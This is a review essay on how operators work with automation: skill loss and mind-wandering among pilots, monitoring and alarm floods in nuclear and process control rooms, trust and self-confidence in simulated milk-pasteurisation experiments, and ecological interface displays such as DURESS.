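Casner and colleagues did find a link between attention and performance. They asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots' thoughts were off the flight 20% of the time when the computer navigated and 5% when they navigated themselves. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggested that pilots keep their skills if they follow what the automation is doing and lose them if they let their minds wander. If so, monitoring can itself be practice,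 contrary to Bainbridge's fear. But the study measured attention during a single day in the simulator, and pilots who were weaker to begin with may also have been less inclined to follow the flight.

These pilots also belonged to the generation Bainbridge thought was still drawing on manual skills, so the results don't settle what will happen to later generations. Casner and colleagues warned that their reassuring results on hand-flying may not hold for pilots who never learn it thoroughly.

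### More automation and harder failures

If automation leaves people less prepared to take over, more automation should leave them even less prepared. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. A system that displays a diagnosis has a lower degree of automation ("DOA") than one that also chooses a response, and a system that also carries out the response has a higher degree still.

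In 2014 the same group combined 18 studies that compared different degrees of automation. More automation went with better performance as long as it worked, with an average rank correlation of 0.51. When the automation broke down and people had to do the task themselves, more automation went with worse performance (−0.34, from nine studies). The link with worse performance was much stronger in studies that compared a system that only gave people information with one that also chose an action for them. This fits Bainbridge's view that people keep knowledge by using it to make decisions, but only two of those studies seem to have measured performance after a breakdown.

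The participants in 14 of the 18 studies were students, and they used the automation too briefly to lose skills built up over years. The results are therefore better evidence of people losing track of the situation than of people forgetting how to do the job. The method ranked conditions by whether they differed significantly, so it doesn't measure how much worse people performed.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same effect among expert operators in a full nuclear power plant simulator and did not find it. The automation, a computerised system that helped the operators carry out test procedures, came in several degrees. Wickens and colleagues replied that the fault was in a plant valve, not in this system, and that there is no reason why better help with procedures should make operators worse at dealing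 with a faulty valve. They also objected that the study measured whether operators knew which readings were important, but not whether they knew what those readings were at the time. The operators reported feeling more out of touch with the process at higher degrees of automation.

The objection about the valve is strong because the theory is about what happens when people lose help they have come to rely on. But the objection does not show that the effect occurs among experts, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for complex workplaces.

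Research on drivers has concentrated on attention. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, concluded that drivers know less about what is happening around them if they do other things while the car drives. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that in cars that still require supervision, drivers looked away from the road much more in some studies but not in others. A skilled driver who looks away may still miss a hazard, so these findings do not show whether drivers lose skill.

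One experiment on ships suggests that how people work with automation matters. Gawron reports that Kerstholt and Passenier (2000) gave 30 maritime students one of two systems for diagnosing faults. One did the whole diagnosis by itself. The other gave the same advice, but only after the student entered readings from the affected parts of the ship. Students with the fully automatic system took more incorrect actions. When the experimenters removed both systems, students who had entered the readings themselves looked for faults in a more structured way. They had not controlled the ship by hand any more than the others, but they had taken part in the diagnosis.

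## Reading panels and alarms in control rooms and cockpits

Experiments on detecting failures are tidier than real control rooms, because the experimenters decide what can go wrong and everything else works. In *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant than meets the eye*, Mumaw, Roth and colleagues (2000) studied how operators monitor nuclear plants during normal operation. They concluded that the hard part is working out which changes matter when readings and alarms change all the time, rather than spotting a faint sign of trouble on an otherwise quiet panel.

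*Operator monitoring during normal operations* (1997), an earlier paper on this fieldwork, reports that the researchers observed and interviewed 27 operators at two plants for more than 200 hours. Roth, in *Finishing the Interface Design*, adds that both plants were in Canada. One had an older control room with almost nothing but hard-wired analog instruments, and the other had somewhat more computer displays. The researchers thought that monitoring a plant during normal operations was closer to problem solving than to a vigilance task, where the main problem is staying alert for a rare signal. Roth says people commonly assume it is a vigilance task.

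One reason is that some components or instruments in a nuclear plant are always missing, broken, working imperfectly or under repair, according to the study as summarised in Su and Yurcik's *A Survey and Comparison of Human Monitoring of Complex Networks* (2005). The meaning of a reading therefore depends on what else is happening in the plant. A flow of zero is worrying if the pump should be running, but normal if a maintenance crew has shut the pump off.

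Operators got much of this context from outside the panels, by talking to the previous shift, reading the logs, calling colleagues out in the plant and walking through it. A newcomer who understood the physics perfectly but had missed the shift handover could easily misread the panel.

### Changing the control room to suit the job

Operators at both plants also adapted their instruments, which Roth calls "finishing the design". They found ways to remove meaningless changes, make important information stand out and get information that the designers had not provided. According to Su and Yurcik, the operators created new indicators and alarms and left themselves visible reminders.

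For example, an operator might be filling a tank to 80%, with the level rising by 2% a minute. The tank's high-level alarm normally sounds at 95%. If closing the valve takes a minute, he can move the alarm to 78% and do something else while the tank fills. The alarm now means it is time to close the valve, whereas normally it would mean something had gone wrong. He has to remember to set it back to 95%, or the next operator may misunderstand it.

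Choosing 78% takes a small prediction about the tank, so it might be evidence of an internal model. But the operator may have learned both the trick and the number from a colleague. The researchers did not compare these operators with beginners, so the study cannot show how much of their skill came from experience.

The same research group later observed 11 operators for about 88 hours at a more modern plant, with more automation and more computer displays. *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations* reports that the operators actively kept their workload manageable, and that computer-based control rooms require more knowledge of the interface, as opposed to the plant, than older control rooms do. Operators in a hard-wired room have to find ways to get more out of instruments that are always in the same place, while those using computer displays have to choose what suits the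 situation from many options.

In *Controlling Complex Technical Systems*, Kluge (2014) mentions systems with 1,000 detailed displays to choose from, and warns that operators can lose their overview of the plant because they see only a small part of it at a time. An operator who quickly finds the right display may seem to understand the process especially well when in fact he knows the display menu well.

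Kluge also describes a simple response to a doubtful reading, which is to ask someone to go and look. In refineries, field operators check whether the sensors are correct, and during a disturbance they can confirm or refute what the control room's screens show. The control room operator needs some reason to ask them, but can interpret their answer without an internal model.

### What practised people look at

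When people watch several instruments, how often they look at each one depends more on how the signals behave than on how the instruments display them, according to research by John Senders cited in *Cyber Ergonomics Sampling Behavior*, a set of TU Delft lecture slides. The slides also cite a 1986 finding by Moray that experienced people are more sensitive to the signals' dynamics and statistics.

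The sampling theorem, from communication engineering, shows why this sensitivity is useful. To follow a signal fully, one has to sample it more than twice in the period of its fastest fluctuation. If a pressure gauge's fastest fluctuation takes one minute, the operator should look at it slightly more often than every 30 seconds. If a tank level's takes 20 minutes, looking slightly more often than every 10 minutes is enough.

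An operator can learn how often to check each gauge just by watching the gauges, without knowing how pressure affects the level in a tank. This skill makes good use of limited attention, but it works badly when a gauge sticks, because a stuck gauge seems to need little checking. An operator who knows that the pump is emptying the tank will expect the level to fall, and so has reason to suspect a gauge that doesn't move.

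Airline pilots have to monitor both the aircraft and its autopilot, which has different modes, such as climbing to a chosen altitude or holding it. In a presentation on a planned study of Boeing 747-400 pilots, Mumaw (2000) pointed out that some modes change without any action by the pilot. Pilots also select modes on one panel but see which mode is active on a separate display. Mumaw wanted to know whether monitoring fails because pilots scan their instruments poorly or because they have the wrong expectations about the system.

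In a study published in 2007, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens had twenty experienced 747-400 pilots fly for an hour in a full simulator, with events that made the automation difficult to manage. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, recorded their actions and assessed their knowledge of the automation. The pilots looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, much more than at the mode display. They frequently failed to check that the mode they had selected was active, or to notice when the automation changed the mode.

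Besides the problems with scanning, pilots sometimes looked at the mode display without thinking through what it meant for the aircraft's behaviour. The researchers attributed this partly to gaps in the pilots' understanding of complex modes and partly to automation whose behaviour was hard to see. Mumaw's two explanations therefore both seem to be right.

The pilots' way of looking was probably sensible on most flights, because speed and altitude matter all the time, while the mode display usually shows what the pilot already expects. But a habit that saves attention on ordinary flights can make an unexpected mode change easy to miss. All 20 pilots were experienced, so the study does not show whether beginners would have missed more or fewer changes.

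Eye tracking can't fully show what people know. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* cites the 747 study to show that people can look at something without being aware of it or understanding it. They can also know something without looking at it, for instance if a colleague told them. The paper therefore recommends also using people's own reports and control actions.

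Studies also need to look at both pilots together. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tracked the eyes of 17 Boeing 737 crews. After an accident, investigators often describe the crew's monitoring as inadequate, and Jarvis's work suggests that part of the problem may be that both pilots monitor in parallel. If two pilots have learned to look at the same things at the same times, the second is less of a check on the first.

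Attention can narrow further once something has gone wrong. Moray and Rotenberg reported in 1989 that people dealing with one fault tended to concentrate on it and neglect the rest of the system. Someone in this position could miss a second fault that they would have understood if they had noticed it.

### When it is reasonable to ignore an alarm

A typical alarm sounds when one sensor reading crosses a fixed limit, whatever the reason. Su and Yurcik report that in the nuclear control rooms, the same alarm could go off because a component had failed or because someone was repairing it. Operators could spend a lot of time working out which alarms mattered.

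*Reduction of Nuisance Alarms by Implementing the Alarm Management Lifecycle*, by the engineering consultancy E2G, cites an industry standard that defines a nuisance alarm as one that sounds excessively or unnecessarily, or that does not return to normal after the operator has dealt with the problem. E2G warns that such alarms can make operators lose confidence in the whole alarm system. That loss of confidence would be badly calibrated, because one unreliable alarm is little evidence that the others are unreliable.

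Ignoring an alarm can be skilled, as an invented example shows. A low-flow alarm sounds 100 times a year. A crew is working on the pump for 95 of these alarms, and only one of the 95 signals a real fault. The other five sound when the pump should be running, and four of them are real. An operator who has learned only that this alarm is usually false will assume a 5% chance of a fault each time. If he always ignores it, he will miss all five faults.

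A second operator checks whether anyone is working on the pump when the alarm sounds. The chance of a fault is about 1% if someone is and 80% if no one is. He ignores the 95 alarms that sound during maintenance and investigates the other five, so he misses only one fault. His trust in the alarm is calibrated because he knows about the day's maintenance, and he doesn't need to know anything about fluids.

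The operator needs some understanding of the process to catch the last fault. Work on the pump explains the low flow, but not why the level is falling in the tank that supplies the pump when nothing should be leaving it. An operator who notices this may suspect a leak and investigate an alarm he would otherwise have ignored.

Ignoring alarms can also become a habit. The Christian Science Monitor's *Workers at Ontario Nuclear Plants Asleep at the Switch, Report Says* describes an October 1995 review of the Bruce A nuclear plant. The reviewers found that operators routinely silenced alarms without acknowledging them, which turned off the horn but left a lit panel flashing. During the review, several panels were flashing at once, some for two hours.

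The reviewers considered this a problem. The operators may have known why some of the alarms had come on, but a new flashing light is harder to notice among several old ones. An observer also could not have told whether an operator had considered an alarm and dismissed it or had just silenced it. The same uncertainty arose with Attwood's machineman, who left his valve alone although the paper was slightly heavy.

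### Hundreds of alarms at once

Computers have made alarms much easier to add. Control Global's *Fitting the Workplace to the Worker* reports that process plants commonly went from about 150 alarm lights to more than 2,000 software alarms. Stanton (1994), in *Alarm initiated activities*, criticised industrial alarm systems for concentrating on detecting single events and neglecting what an alarm means for the operator's task. *Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (2024), from the oil and gas producers' association IOGP, still lists alarm overload, nuisance alarms and unclear distinctions between alarms and status changes as problems.

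These problems are worst in an alarm flood, when one failure sets off many alarms. If a main pump stops, the flow falls, temperatures and pressures move out of their normal ranges, and safety equipment starts up. Each change can trigger more alarms. Kluge cites an estimate that a severe failure in a nuclear plant could make 500 alarm indicators change in the first minute and more than 800 in the first two.

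The crew at Three Mile Island faced a flood of alarms in 1979. Steven Shorrock, a human-factors specialist, writes that alarm handling played a part in later accidents, including the 1994 explosion and fires at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven and the 1996 Channel Tunnel fire. He says alarm floods and poor prioritisation have kept people from detecting important alarms and understanding the state of the system.

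The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, reviewed research on alarms when it revised its guidance in 2000. In one study, operators preferred no more than 15 on-screen messages a minute, and they missed more alarms when the rate went up. Another study found that halving the number of alarms had little effect on performance. This makes sense, because half of 500 alarms in a minute is still far too many to read.

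The NRC concluded that the total number of alarms matters less than their rate, their predictability, whether they form a familiar pattern, and the complexity of the operator's current task. An experienced operator who recognises 50 alarms as the usual result of losing a certain pump has, in effect, one event to deal with. This looks like Rasmussen's rule-based behaviour. As with Shepherd's trainees, this recognition is little help with a new fault, which may even resemble a familiar one.

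When a pump fails, an operator with a good internal model could work out which alarms should follow and look for any that do not fit, which might come from a second fault or a broken sensor. An expected alarm that fails to appear would also be informative. But this reasoning takes time, and operators have very little during a flood of alarms.

The NRC also tested alarm systems with professional operators. Six two-person crews each completed 16 simulated trials, half simple and half complex. They used eight versions of the alarm system, which differed in how much they reduced the number of alarms, whether they hid less important alarms or only ranked them lower, and how they displayed alarms. According to the NRC, these differences had few significant effects on the plant or on the operators' performance. The operators' own ratings differed more clearly between designs.

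The researchers thought this was partly because all the versions were fairly good and partly because operators changed how they gathered information to make up for the differences. This fits the field studies, where operators also worked around the design of their control rooms. But with only six crews, the experiment could easily have missed moderate effects.

### How operators organise what they know

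The petrochemical study that ShadowBox Training describes comes from a project by Gary Klein, Ron Besuijen and a colleague for the Center for Operator Performance. Their description of the eight operators' mental models covers how the system works, how it fails, what workarounds exist and what confuses people about it.

For example, operators of a heated tank might work around a doubtful temperature probe by checking it against a second one further along the pipe. They might also confuse the target temperature with the measured one because the two numbers appear side by side.

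The study uses "mental model" so broadly that the term comes close to meaning everything an operator knows about the job, which Rouse and Morris warned against. It covered eight operators and is a good source of ideas about what experienced people know, but it does not show that those who know more are better at recognising false readings.

Oboznov, Chernetskaya and Bessonova (2017), in *Structure of conceptual models in the senior operating staff*, looked more closely at knowledge of the process. They studied 64 senior reactor operators, with six months to 34 years in the job, at five Russian nuclear plants. Two expert operators first chose 32 key features of a power unit: eight jobs, eight duties, eight pieces or systems of equipment and eight measured quantities, such as electrical output. Each participant then rated how strongly each pair of features was linked, on a scale from 1 to 7,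 for a total of 496 ratings.

A rating of 6 or 7 meant that a change in one of two technical features would always or almost always change the other, and a rating of 1 or 2 meant that it would do so very rarely, if ever. The researchers used a statistical method to turn these ratings into a map that placed strongly linked features close together. On the average map, one direction followed the process from the reactor to the turbine, and the other ran from the staff who carry out the work to those who supervise it.

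Operators had this general scheme however long they had worked. Oboznov and colleagues mention earlier studies in which skilled operators organised their knowledge in similar ways to one another and very differently from novices. If that holds here, the difference may appear during training or in the first months of the job, since operators with only six months' experience already had the scheme. Their study included no novices, so it could not check this.

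Operators differed in how many links they considered strong. The researchers sorted them into two groups, one of which rated 41% of links as strong and the other 13%. They also asked each operator's supervisor, a training instructor and a psychologist who worked on emergency training to rate the operator's professional efficiency. Operators who saw more strong links between the reactor and the turbine tended to get higher ratings. The highest-rated operators could work independently in both normal and abnormal conditions.

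The highest-rated operator's map had five clusters, the largest of which contained 12 features of the reactor department and 6 of the turbine department. The lowest-rated operator's map had ten clusters, most with only two or three features from a single department.

Links between departments would help because a problem in one can show up in another. If the turbine suddenly stops taking steam, for example, heat builds up on the reactor side. An operator who thinks only about the reactor may look for the cause in the wrong place or doubt a correct temperature reading, while one who connects the two will check the turbine.

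But a link that operators rate as strong may not be correct. On average, the operators rated 48% of the links between technical features as weak and only 28% as strong. Oboznov and colleagues thought this was realistic for such a complicated plant, but they did not check individual ratings against how the plant behaves. The group that rated more links between technical features as strong also did so for links between the operators' jobs. People who prefer high numbers would produce the same result, and if they are also more confident, they might impress their supervisors more.

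The study still comes closest of those here to showing a model of the process, because believing that one quantity will change another is at least a prediction. The control-room studies mainly show that experienced operators know what is normal today and where to find out more. The 747 pilots had well-practised scanning habits, but some did not understand the automation well enough to interpret what they saw. A direct test would give operators an unfamiliar fault, ask them which readings should change and in what order, and include one false reading among the true ones. An operator who relied only on knowing where to look would have no particular reason to pick out the false reading.

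## A simulated pasteurisation plant: how operators come to trust or distrust automation

In a simulation, researchers can break a pump to find out whether operators stop relying on it, which they cannot do in a nuclear plant. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, gave people a simulated milk plant with a pump they could run by hand or leave to an automatic controller. The researchers then introduced faults and asked people how much they trusted the pump.

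### A pump that could be wrong in two ways

Jieun Lee (2020) rebuilt the plant to repeat the experiment and describes how it works in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. Raw milk flows into a vat, and a pump sends it through a heater. Milk that leaves the heater at 70 to 85 °C counts as pasteurised. Cooler milk goes back to the vat, and hotter milk burns and is wasted. The operator controls the heater's steam by hand and chooses between manual and automatic control of the pump. The aim is to pasteurise as much milk as possible without letting the vat run empty, which shuts the plant down.

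In one of Muir and Moray's experiments, six engineering students ran nine versions of this plant. The pump delivered exactly the requested flow, was wrong by a constant proportion, or varied at random. The display of the pump's flow was also accurate, constantly wrong or randomly wrong, and the nine versions covered every combination. In Jieun Lee's version, the constant errors added 10%, and the pump's random errors had a standard deviation of 2%.

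A fault in the pump and a fault in its display can look the same. Suppose milk flows into the vat at 20 litres a second and the operator sets the pump to 20. The display will read 22 if the pump moves 22 and the display is accurate, or if the pump moves 20 and the display adds 10%. The operator can tell which is wrong from the vat level, as long as all the milk is hot enough to leave the plant. If the pump is wrong, the vat loses 2 litres a second, so 500 litres would last just over four minutes. If the display is wrong, the level does not change. An operator who looks only at the flow reading would turn the pump down in both cases, and if the display was the one at fault, the vat would start to fill.

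### Trust, use and monitoring

Muir and Moray found that trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced it, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. The students trusted an accurate pump most, one with a constant error less, and one with random errors least. Errors in the display affected trust in the same way.

Lee and See point out in their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, that a small unpredictable fault damaged trust more than a large constant one. This is reasonable, because an operator can correct for a constant error. If the pump always delivers 10% too much, the operator can ask for about 18.2 litres a second to get 20, but no such adjustment works for random errors.

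People used the automation when they trusted it and ran the plant by hand when they distrusted it. They also monitored the automation less when they trusted it. This frees attention for other tasks, but an operator who seldom checks a controller may miss its occasional faults and keep trusting it too much.

Distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components or other systems. The spread within a component was unwarranted in this experiment, because the experimenters had set the errors in control and display separately. In a real plant, however, the controller and the display may use the same sensor, and then a fault in one is a good reason to suspect the other. An operator has to know how the parts are connected to judge how far distrust should spread.

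Six people is a very small sample for drawing conclusions about trust in general. Jieun Lee repeated the experiment in Japan, first with 12 male students and then with 12 engineering students, half of them women. The analysis left out three people from the first group and two from the second because they let the plant shut down.

| | Original | First replication | Second replication |
|---|---|---|---|
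| People in the analysis | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Time with the pump on automatic | 12% | 64% | 27% |
| Correlation between trust in the pump and use of its controller | High and positive | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Errors that significantly lowered overall trust | In the pump and in its display | Random errors in the display | Random errors in the display |

The correlation of 0.09 could easily be due to chance. The link was weak partly because some people had a fixed habit. In the first replication, three people ran the pump only by hand and three left it on automatic throughout, whatever the faults. In the original experiment, the students ran the pump by hand 88% of the time. Trust probably does affect use, but these experiments give little idea of how strongly.

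### How trust fell and recovered

John D. Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), which Moray supervised, followed trust over a longer period. Lee and Moray published the first experiment the same year. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the plant as now having two pumps and a heater, each with manual and automatic control. People completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately.

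Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault. Lee and See report that trust recovered over several trials if the fault was temporary. If the fault continued, trust declined until people understood the fault and learned to work around it. Trust did not fully recover when the automation became reliable again. Lee and See suggest this may be partly because people had switched to manual control and so could no longer see how well the automatic controller was working.

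Lee and Moray described these changes with a time-series model, in which trust on one trial depends on trust on the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a fault occurs. With invented numbers and steady output, it might look like this:

trust now = 0.6 × previous trust + 3.2 − 3 × fault,

where "fault" is 1 on a trial with a fault and 0 otherwise. Trust settles at 8 while the pump works. A single fault cuts it to 5, and on the next three trials it climbs to 6.2, 6.9 and 7.4. A larger multiplier than 0.6 would make trust recover more slowly.

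The model describes how experience changes trust, but it does not include what the operator knows about the fault. It would predict the same recovery of trust for an operator who had traced the problem to a worn valve and seen a mechanic replace it as for one who knew that the mechanic had replaced the wrong valve. The first might reasonably trust the pump again at once, while the second should not trust it more after two good trials.

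Yang and colleagues found that trust does not exactly follow the automation's performance. They had 75 adults pick out pictures they had seen before, with help from a computer whose advice was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Wrong advice reduced trust more when the person's final answer was also wrong. Right advice increased trust more when the person had first chosen the wrong picture. People therefore judged the advice partly by how things turned out for them, not only by whether it was right.

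### Trust compared with self-confidence

A person who trusts an automatic controller may still prefer to do the job himself. In the second of John D. Lee's experiments, which Lee and Moray published in 1994, people rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. Their choice between manual and automatic control depended on the difference between the two ratings. Pak, McLaughlin and Baldwin (2016), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, summarise the finding by saying that people often forgo automation when their confidence in doing the task exceeds their trust in the automation.

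For example, suppose Anna rates her trust in the pump's controller at 7 out of 10 and her own skill at 8. Ben rates his trust at 5 and his skill at 4. Trust minus self-confidence is −1 for Anna and +1 for Ben, so Anna runs the pump by hand and Ben leaves it on automatic, even though Anna trusts the controller more than he does. If a fault then cuts Ben's trust to 3, the difference becomes −1 and he takes over too. He now sees less of the controller, so his trust has little chance to recover, while practice may increase his confidence in his own skill. A small initial difference can therefore lead one person to use automation nearly all the time and another to avoid it.

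A time-series model based on trust, self-confidence and each person's general bias towards manual or automatic control accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much people used the three automatic controllers. This is a good fit, but trust and self-confidence explain only part of it. A third experiment with different faults supported the model and showed that people's biases matched their general attitudes to automation.

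Jieun Lee's second replication gives the rule weaker support. The ten students ran nine plants each, which gave 90 comparisons of trust and self-confidence. They had the pump on automatic 31% of the time when trust was higher and 25% of the time when self-confidence was higher. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is small and based on only ten people.

The rule also applies to automation that a person can turn on and off, which Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, distinguishes from automation that is always present. A small body of research suggests that a combination of trust and self-confidence affects whether people use this kind of automation, while its accuracy and the difficulty of the task do not. If accuracy matters only through what people believe about it, they can make bad choices when those beliefs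 are wrong.

People can misjudge their own skill as well as the automation's. Lee and See describe a 1993 study in which people had more confidence in their own ability than in an automatic system, even though it did exactly as well as they did. The experimenters had based its performance on the people's own behaviour. An operator might therefore judge a controller's reliability accurately and still turn it off when it would do better than he would.

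### What people learned about the faults

Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that can support trust in automation. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is what its designers built it for.

An operator of the milk plant might trust the pump's controller because of its past performance, having seen it keep the vat at the right level for a month. If he also knows about its process, in which it works out the flow from a sensor in the vat, he can predict that it will go wrong when the sensor sticks, even if he has never seen this happen. If he knows that its designers' purpose was to control the pump during normal production, he will be wary of using it while someone is cleaning the pipes. Past performance alone gives him little reason to expect a failure in conditions he has not met.

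The experiments show clearly that trust followed performance, but there is less evidence that people understood the process. Muir and Moray reported, according to Jieun Lee, that their operators could detect the errors and tell pump errors from display errors. In the first replication, though, nine of the 12 students knew there were errors but could not say how the two kinds differed.

This confusion affected trust in the second replication, where the students rated their trust in the pump's control and in its display separately, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their trust in the control averaged 71 when the pump was accurate but its display varied at random, and 78 when the pump delivered 10% too much but the display was accurate. Errors in the display significantly affected trust in the control, but errors in the control itself did not. The students do not seem to have used the level in the vat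 to work out what was wrong.

They may have had little reason to do so, because they ran each faulty plant only once in this replication and some of the errors were small. After their first run with the automatic controller, nine of the 12 said they were not confident they completely understood the pump system. An operator with more time, or one who had to find and repair the fault, might have reasoned more carefully.

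People in these experiments could learn where a fault was and roughly how bad it was, but they had little chance to learn when the automation would fail. In Muir and Moray's experiment, each version of the plant had its own errors, and in Lee and Moray's, the experimenters chose which trials had faults. The pump did not, for instance, fail only when the milk was cold, so we cannot tell from these studies whether people would have learned such a pattern.

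Lee and See cite other research in which people did adjust their trust to the situation. In a study from 2000, training helped air traffic controllers match their trust to how reliable a decision aid was in different situations. In another study that year, pilots divided their attention better between a display's predictions of aircraft movements and the raw data when they knew the display was not completely reliable. In both studies, people knew about the automation's limits, which is different from having used it for a long time.

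Muir expected trust in a machine to develop as trust between people is supposed to. It would depend first on whether the machine's actions were predictable, then on whether the machine was dependable, and finally on faith that it would cope with future situations. In the original experiment, trust developed in the opposite order, starting with faith. Lee and See explain that people had read a description of the automation's purpose before they saw how well it worked, so they had a reason for faith before they had any experience of it.

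Later studies did not find this order either. Dependability was the best predictor of overall trust throughout Jieun Lee's first replication and at most points in the second. In two experiments reported in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (2020), Long, Lee and colleagues also found that dependability came first and that predictability and faith became important later. The ratings are closely related and the groups were small, so the exact order is uncertain. It probably depends on what people have been able to learn at each point, as Lee and See argue.

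### Do experts trust automation more accurately?

The pasteurisation experiments do not show whether experienced operators know better than beginners when to trust automation, because none of them compared experts with novices. Muir's participants included graduate students with experience of process control or thermodynamics, but there was no matching group without it. Muir and Moray also found that trust changed very little with experience of the plant, with a few exceptions.

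A 1996 study by Victor Riley compared pilots with students. The pilots trusted and relied on automation more, while the students were more confident in themselves and more inclined to do the task by hand. These results give some reason to think that experience matters, and it probably does, but greater trust is not necessarily well calibrated. Lee and See attribute the difference to pilots being used to automation, which could also make them rely on it when they should not.

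There is some evidence that it does. Even highly experienced pilots often missed failures in reliable automation when they had several tasks to do.

A general willingness to trust is also a poor predictor of how well someone monitors automation. In a 1993 study that Lee and See describe, when the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53% of failures, while those who scored low detected 19%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the automation can do, but say this needs more research.

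To test whether experts calibrate their trust better, an experiment would need automation that works well in some situations and badly in others. The experimenters would compare how much experts' and novices' trust changed between those situations. This would measure what Lee and See call the resolution of trust, which is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. An expert who always rates their trust in the controller at 6 out of 10 has poor resolution, even if 6 is right on average.

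Recent research has not settled how years of work affect operators' trust in automation. *The Interplay Between Driver Dynamic Trust and Their Self-Confidence in Monitoring Automation* (2025) looks at how drivers' trust relates to their self-confidence from moment to moment. Renata and Lee, in *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, point out that studies of how individuals and teams come to trust automation typically last only hours or days. Researchers have often assumed that trust converges over time, but they think small disturbances might lead it to different end points on long missions, such as deep space exploration.

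If so, long experience could leave two equally skilled operators with very different opinions of the same controller. First impressions make this more likely, since Lee and See report that people who first encounter automation when it is unreliable trust and use it less after it improves. An operator who remembers a new system's unreliable first month may still distrust it years later, while a newcomer who has seen only the improved version trusts it about the right amount.

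Expertise should still improve calibration when it includes knowledge of the automation, but years in the job do not guarantee that knowledge.

### Why operators switch off software that works

Many plants have advanced control or optimisation software, which adjusts several controllers together to save energy or increase production. Operators can often switch it off, and their reasons may have little to do with its average performance.

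One reason operators distrust automation is that it does things they do not expect. Suppose an operator of the milk plant has always heated the milk to about 77 °C, and new software lowers this to 71 °C to save steam. The milk is still above the minimum of 70 °C, but the software looks to the operator as if it is about to make a mistake, so he turns it off. Lee and See note that automation can lose operators' trust when it behaves differently from what they expect, even if it performs well.

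The operator may also be right. If the thermometer reads 1.5 degrees too high, the milk is really at 69.5 °C and will go back to the vat. He may keep it at 77 because he knows the thermometer drifts, which the software's designers did not allow for, or he may be following a habit someone taught him 20 years ago. To find out, someone would have to ask him why he wants the margin and then check the thermometer.

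Operators also lose information when a computer takes over. In a 1988 study of computerised workplaces, cited by Lee and See, Shoshana Zuboff found that operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers. One told her that he used to judge how a boiler was running by its sound and the colour of the fire, and felt uncomfortable away from them. These signs had let him check the instruments. But operators who had already worked with computer systems trusted and accepted them more.

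In a study by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), people could hand over a pump in a pasteurisation plant to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another person. The same controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust was more closely related to the decision to hand over control when people thought they were dealing with a machine. One possible explanation is that they felt they shared responsibility with the other person but remained solely responsible for the machine's mistakes. Operators who have to answer for failures may therefore want more from the software than good average performance.

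An operator may leave the software off because setting it up takes longer than doing the job by hand, or because he has no time to turn it on. Training him to trust it more would not help in these cases.

Lee and See recommend designing for appropriate trust, which is not always greater trust. Designers could show how the automation has performed in different situations and display its intermediate results in a form that operators understand. In the milk plant, the software might show that it has chosen 71 °C to save steam and that it assumes the thermometer is accurate to within half a degree. An operator who knows that the thermometer is less accurate could then correct the assumption and leave the software on. Lee and See also suggest that a simpler but less capable controller may sometimes be better, if operators understand it well enough to know when to use it.

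## DURESS: displays that show how the process works, and what happens when a sensor fails

The milk plant's operator could correct the software's assumption about the thermometer only if the screen showed that assumption. In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) similarly proposed that screens show the physical relations that govern a plant, such as the balance between the water entering and leaving a tank. Operators could then see these relations instead of having to remember them. The name "ecological" comes from a school of psychology that studies organisms together with their surroundings.

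Vicente and Rasmussen were mainly concerned with events that nobody has planned for. Operators have practised handling routine events, and they have procedures and automatic controllers for rare events that the designers foresaw. Neither helps with events the designers did not foresee. Rasmussen's group at Risø had reviewed 29 serious cases in the nuclear industry and 100 air accidents, and found that the errors behind them arose when people faced such unfamiliar situations.

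Designers cannot foresee every fault, but they know how the plant behaves when it is intact. For example, water that enters a tank must either leave it or raise the level. Vicente and Rasmussen argued that a fault breaks at least one such relation, so an operator who can see these relations has a chance of noticing a fault the designers didn't foresee.

They also cited the idea behind Conant and Ashby's theorem, but applied it to the operator and the machine together. Part of the model of the plant could be on the screen, so the operator would need to keep less of it in his head.

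### Two reservoirs and their balances

Vicente tested the proposal on DURESS (dual reservoir system simulation), a simulated system with two pumps and two reservoirs. Each pump can send water through valves to either reservoir, and each reservoir has its own heater. The operator has to keep one reservoir at 40 °C and the other at 20 °C while supplying as much water as outside users demand.

The conventional display is a diagram of the pumps, valves and heaters with their settings, along with the temperature, volume and demand for each reservoir, 16 quantities in all. The ecological display adds 18 more, including flows and amounts of energy, and draws the balances between them. For each reservoir, a bar at the top shows how much water is entering, a bar at the bottom shows how much is leaving, and a line joins their ends. If the top bar is wider, the shape looks like a funnel filling up,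 and the slope of the line shows how fast. If the bars are equal, the line is vertical and the volume should stay the same.

A second funnel shows the balance of energy, and a drawing between the two shows how energy and volume determine the temperature. The relation is

temperature = energy ÷ (volume × a constant).

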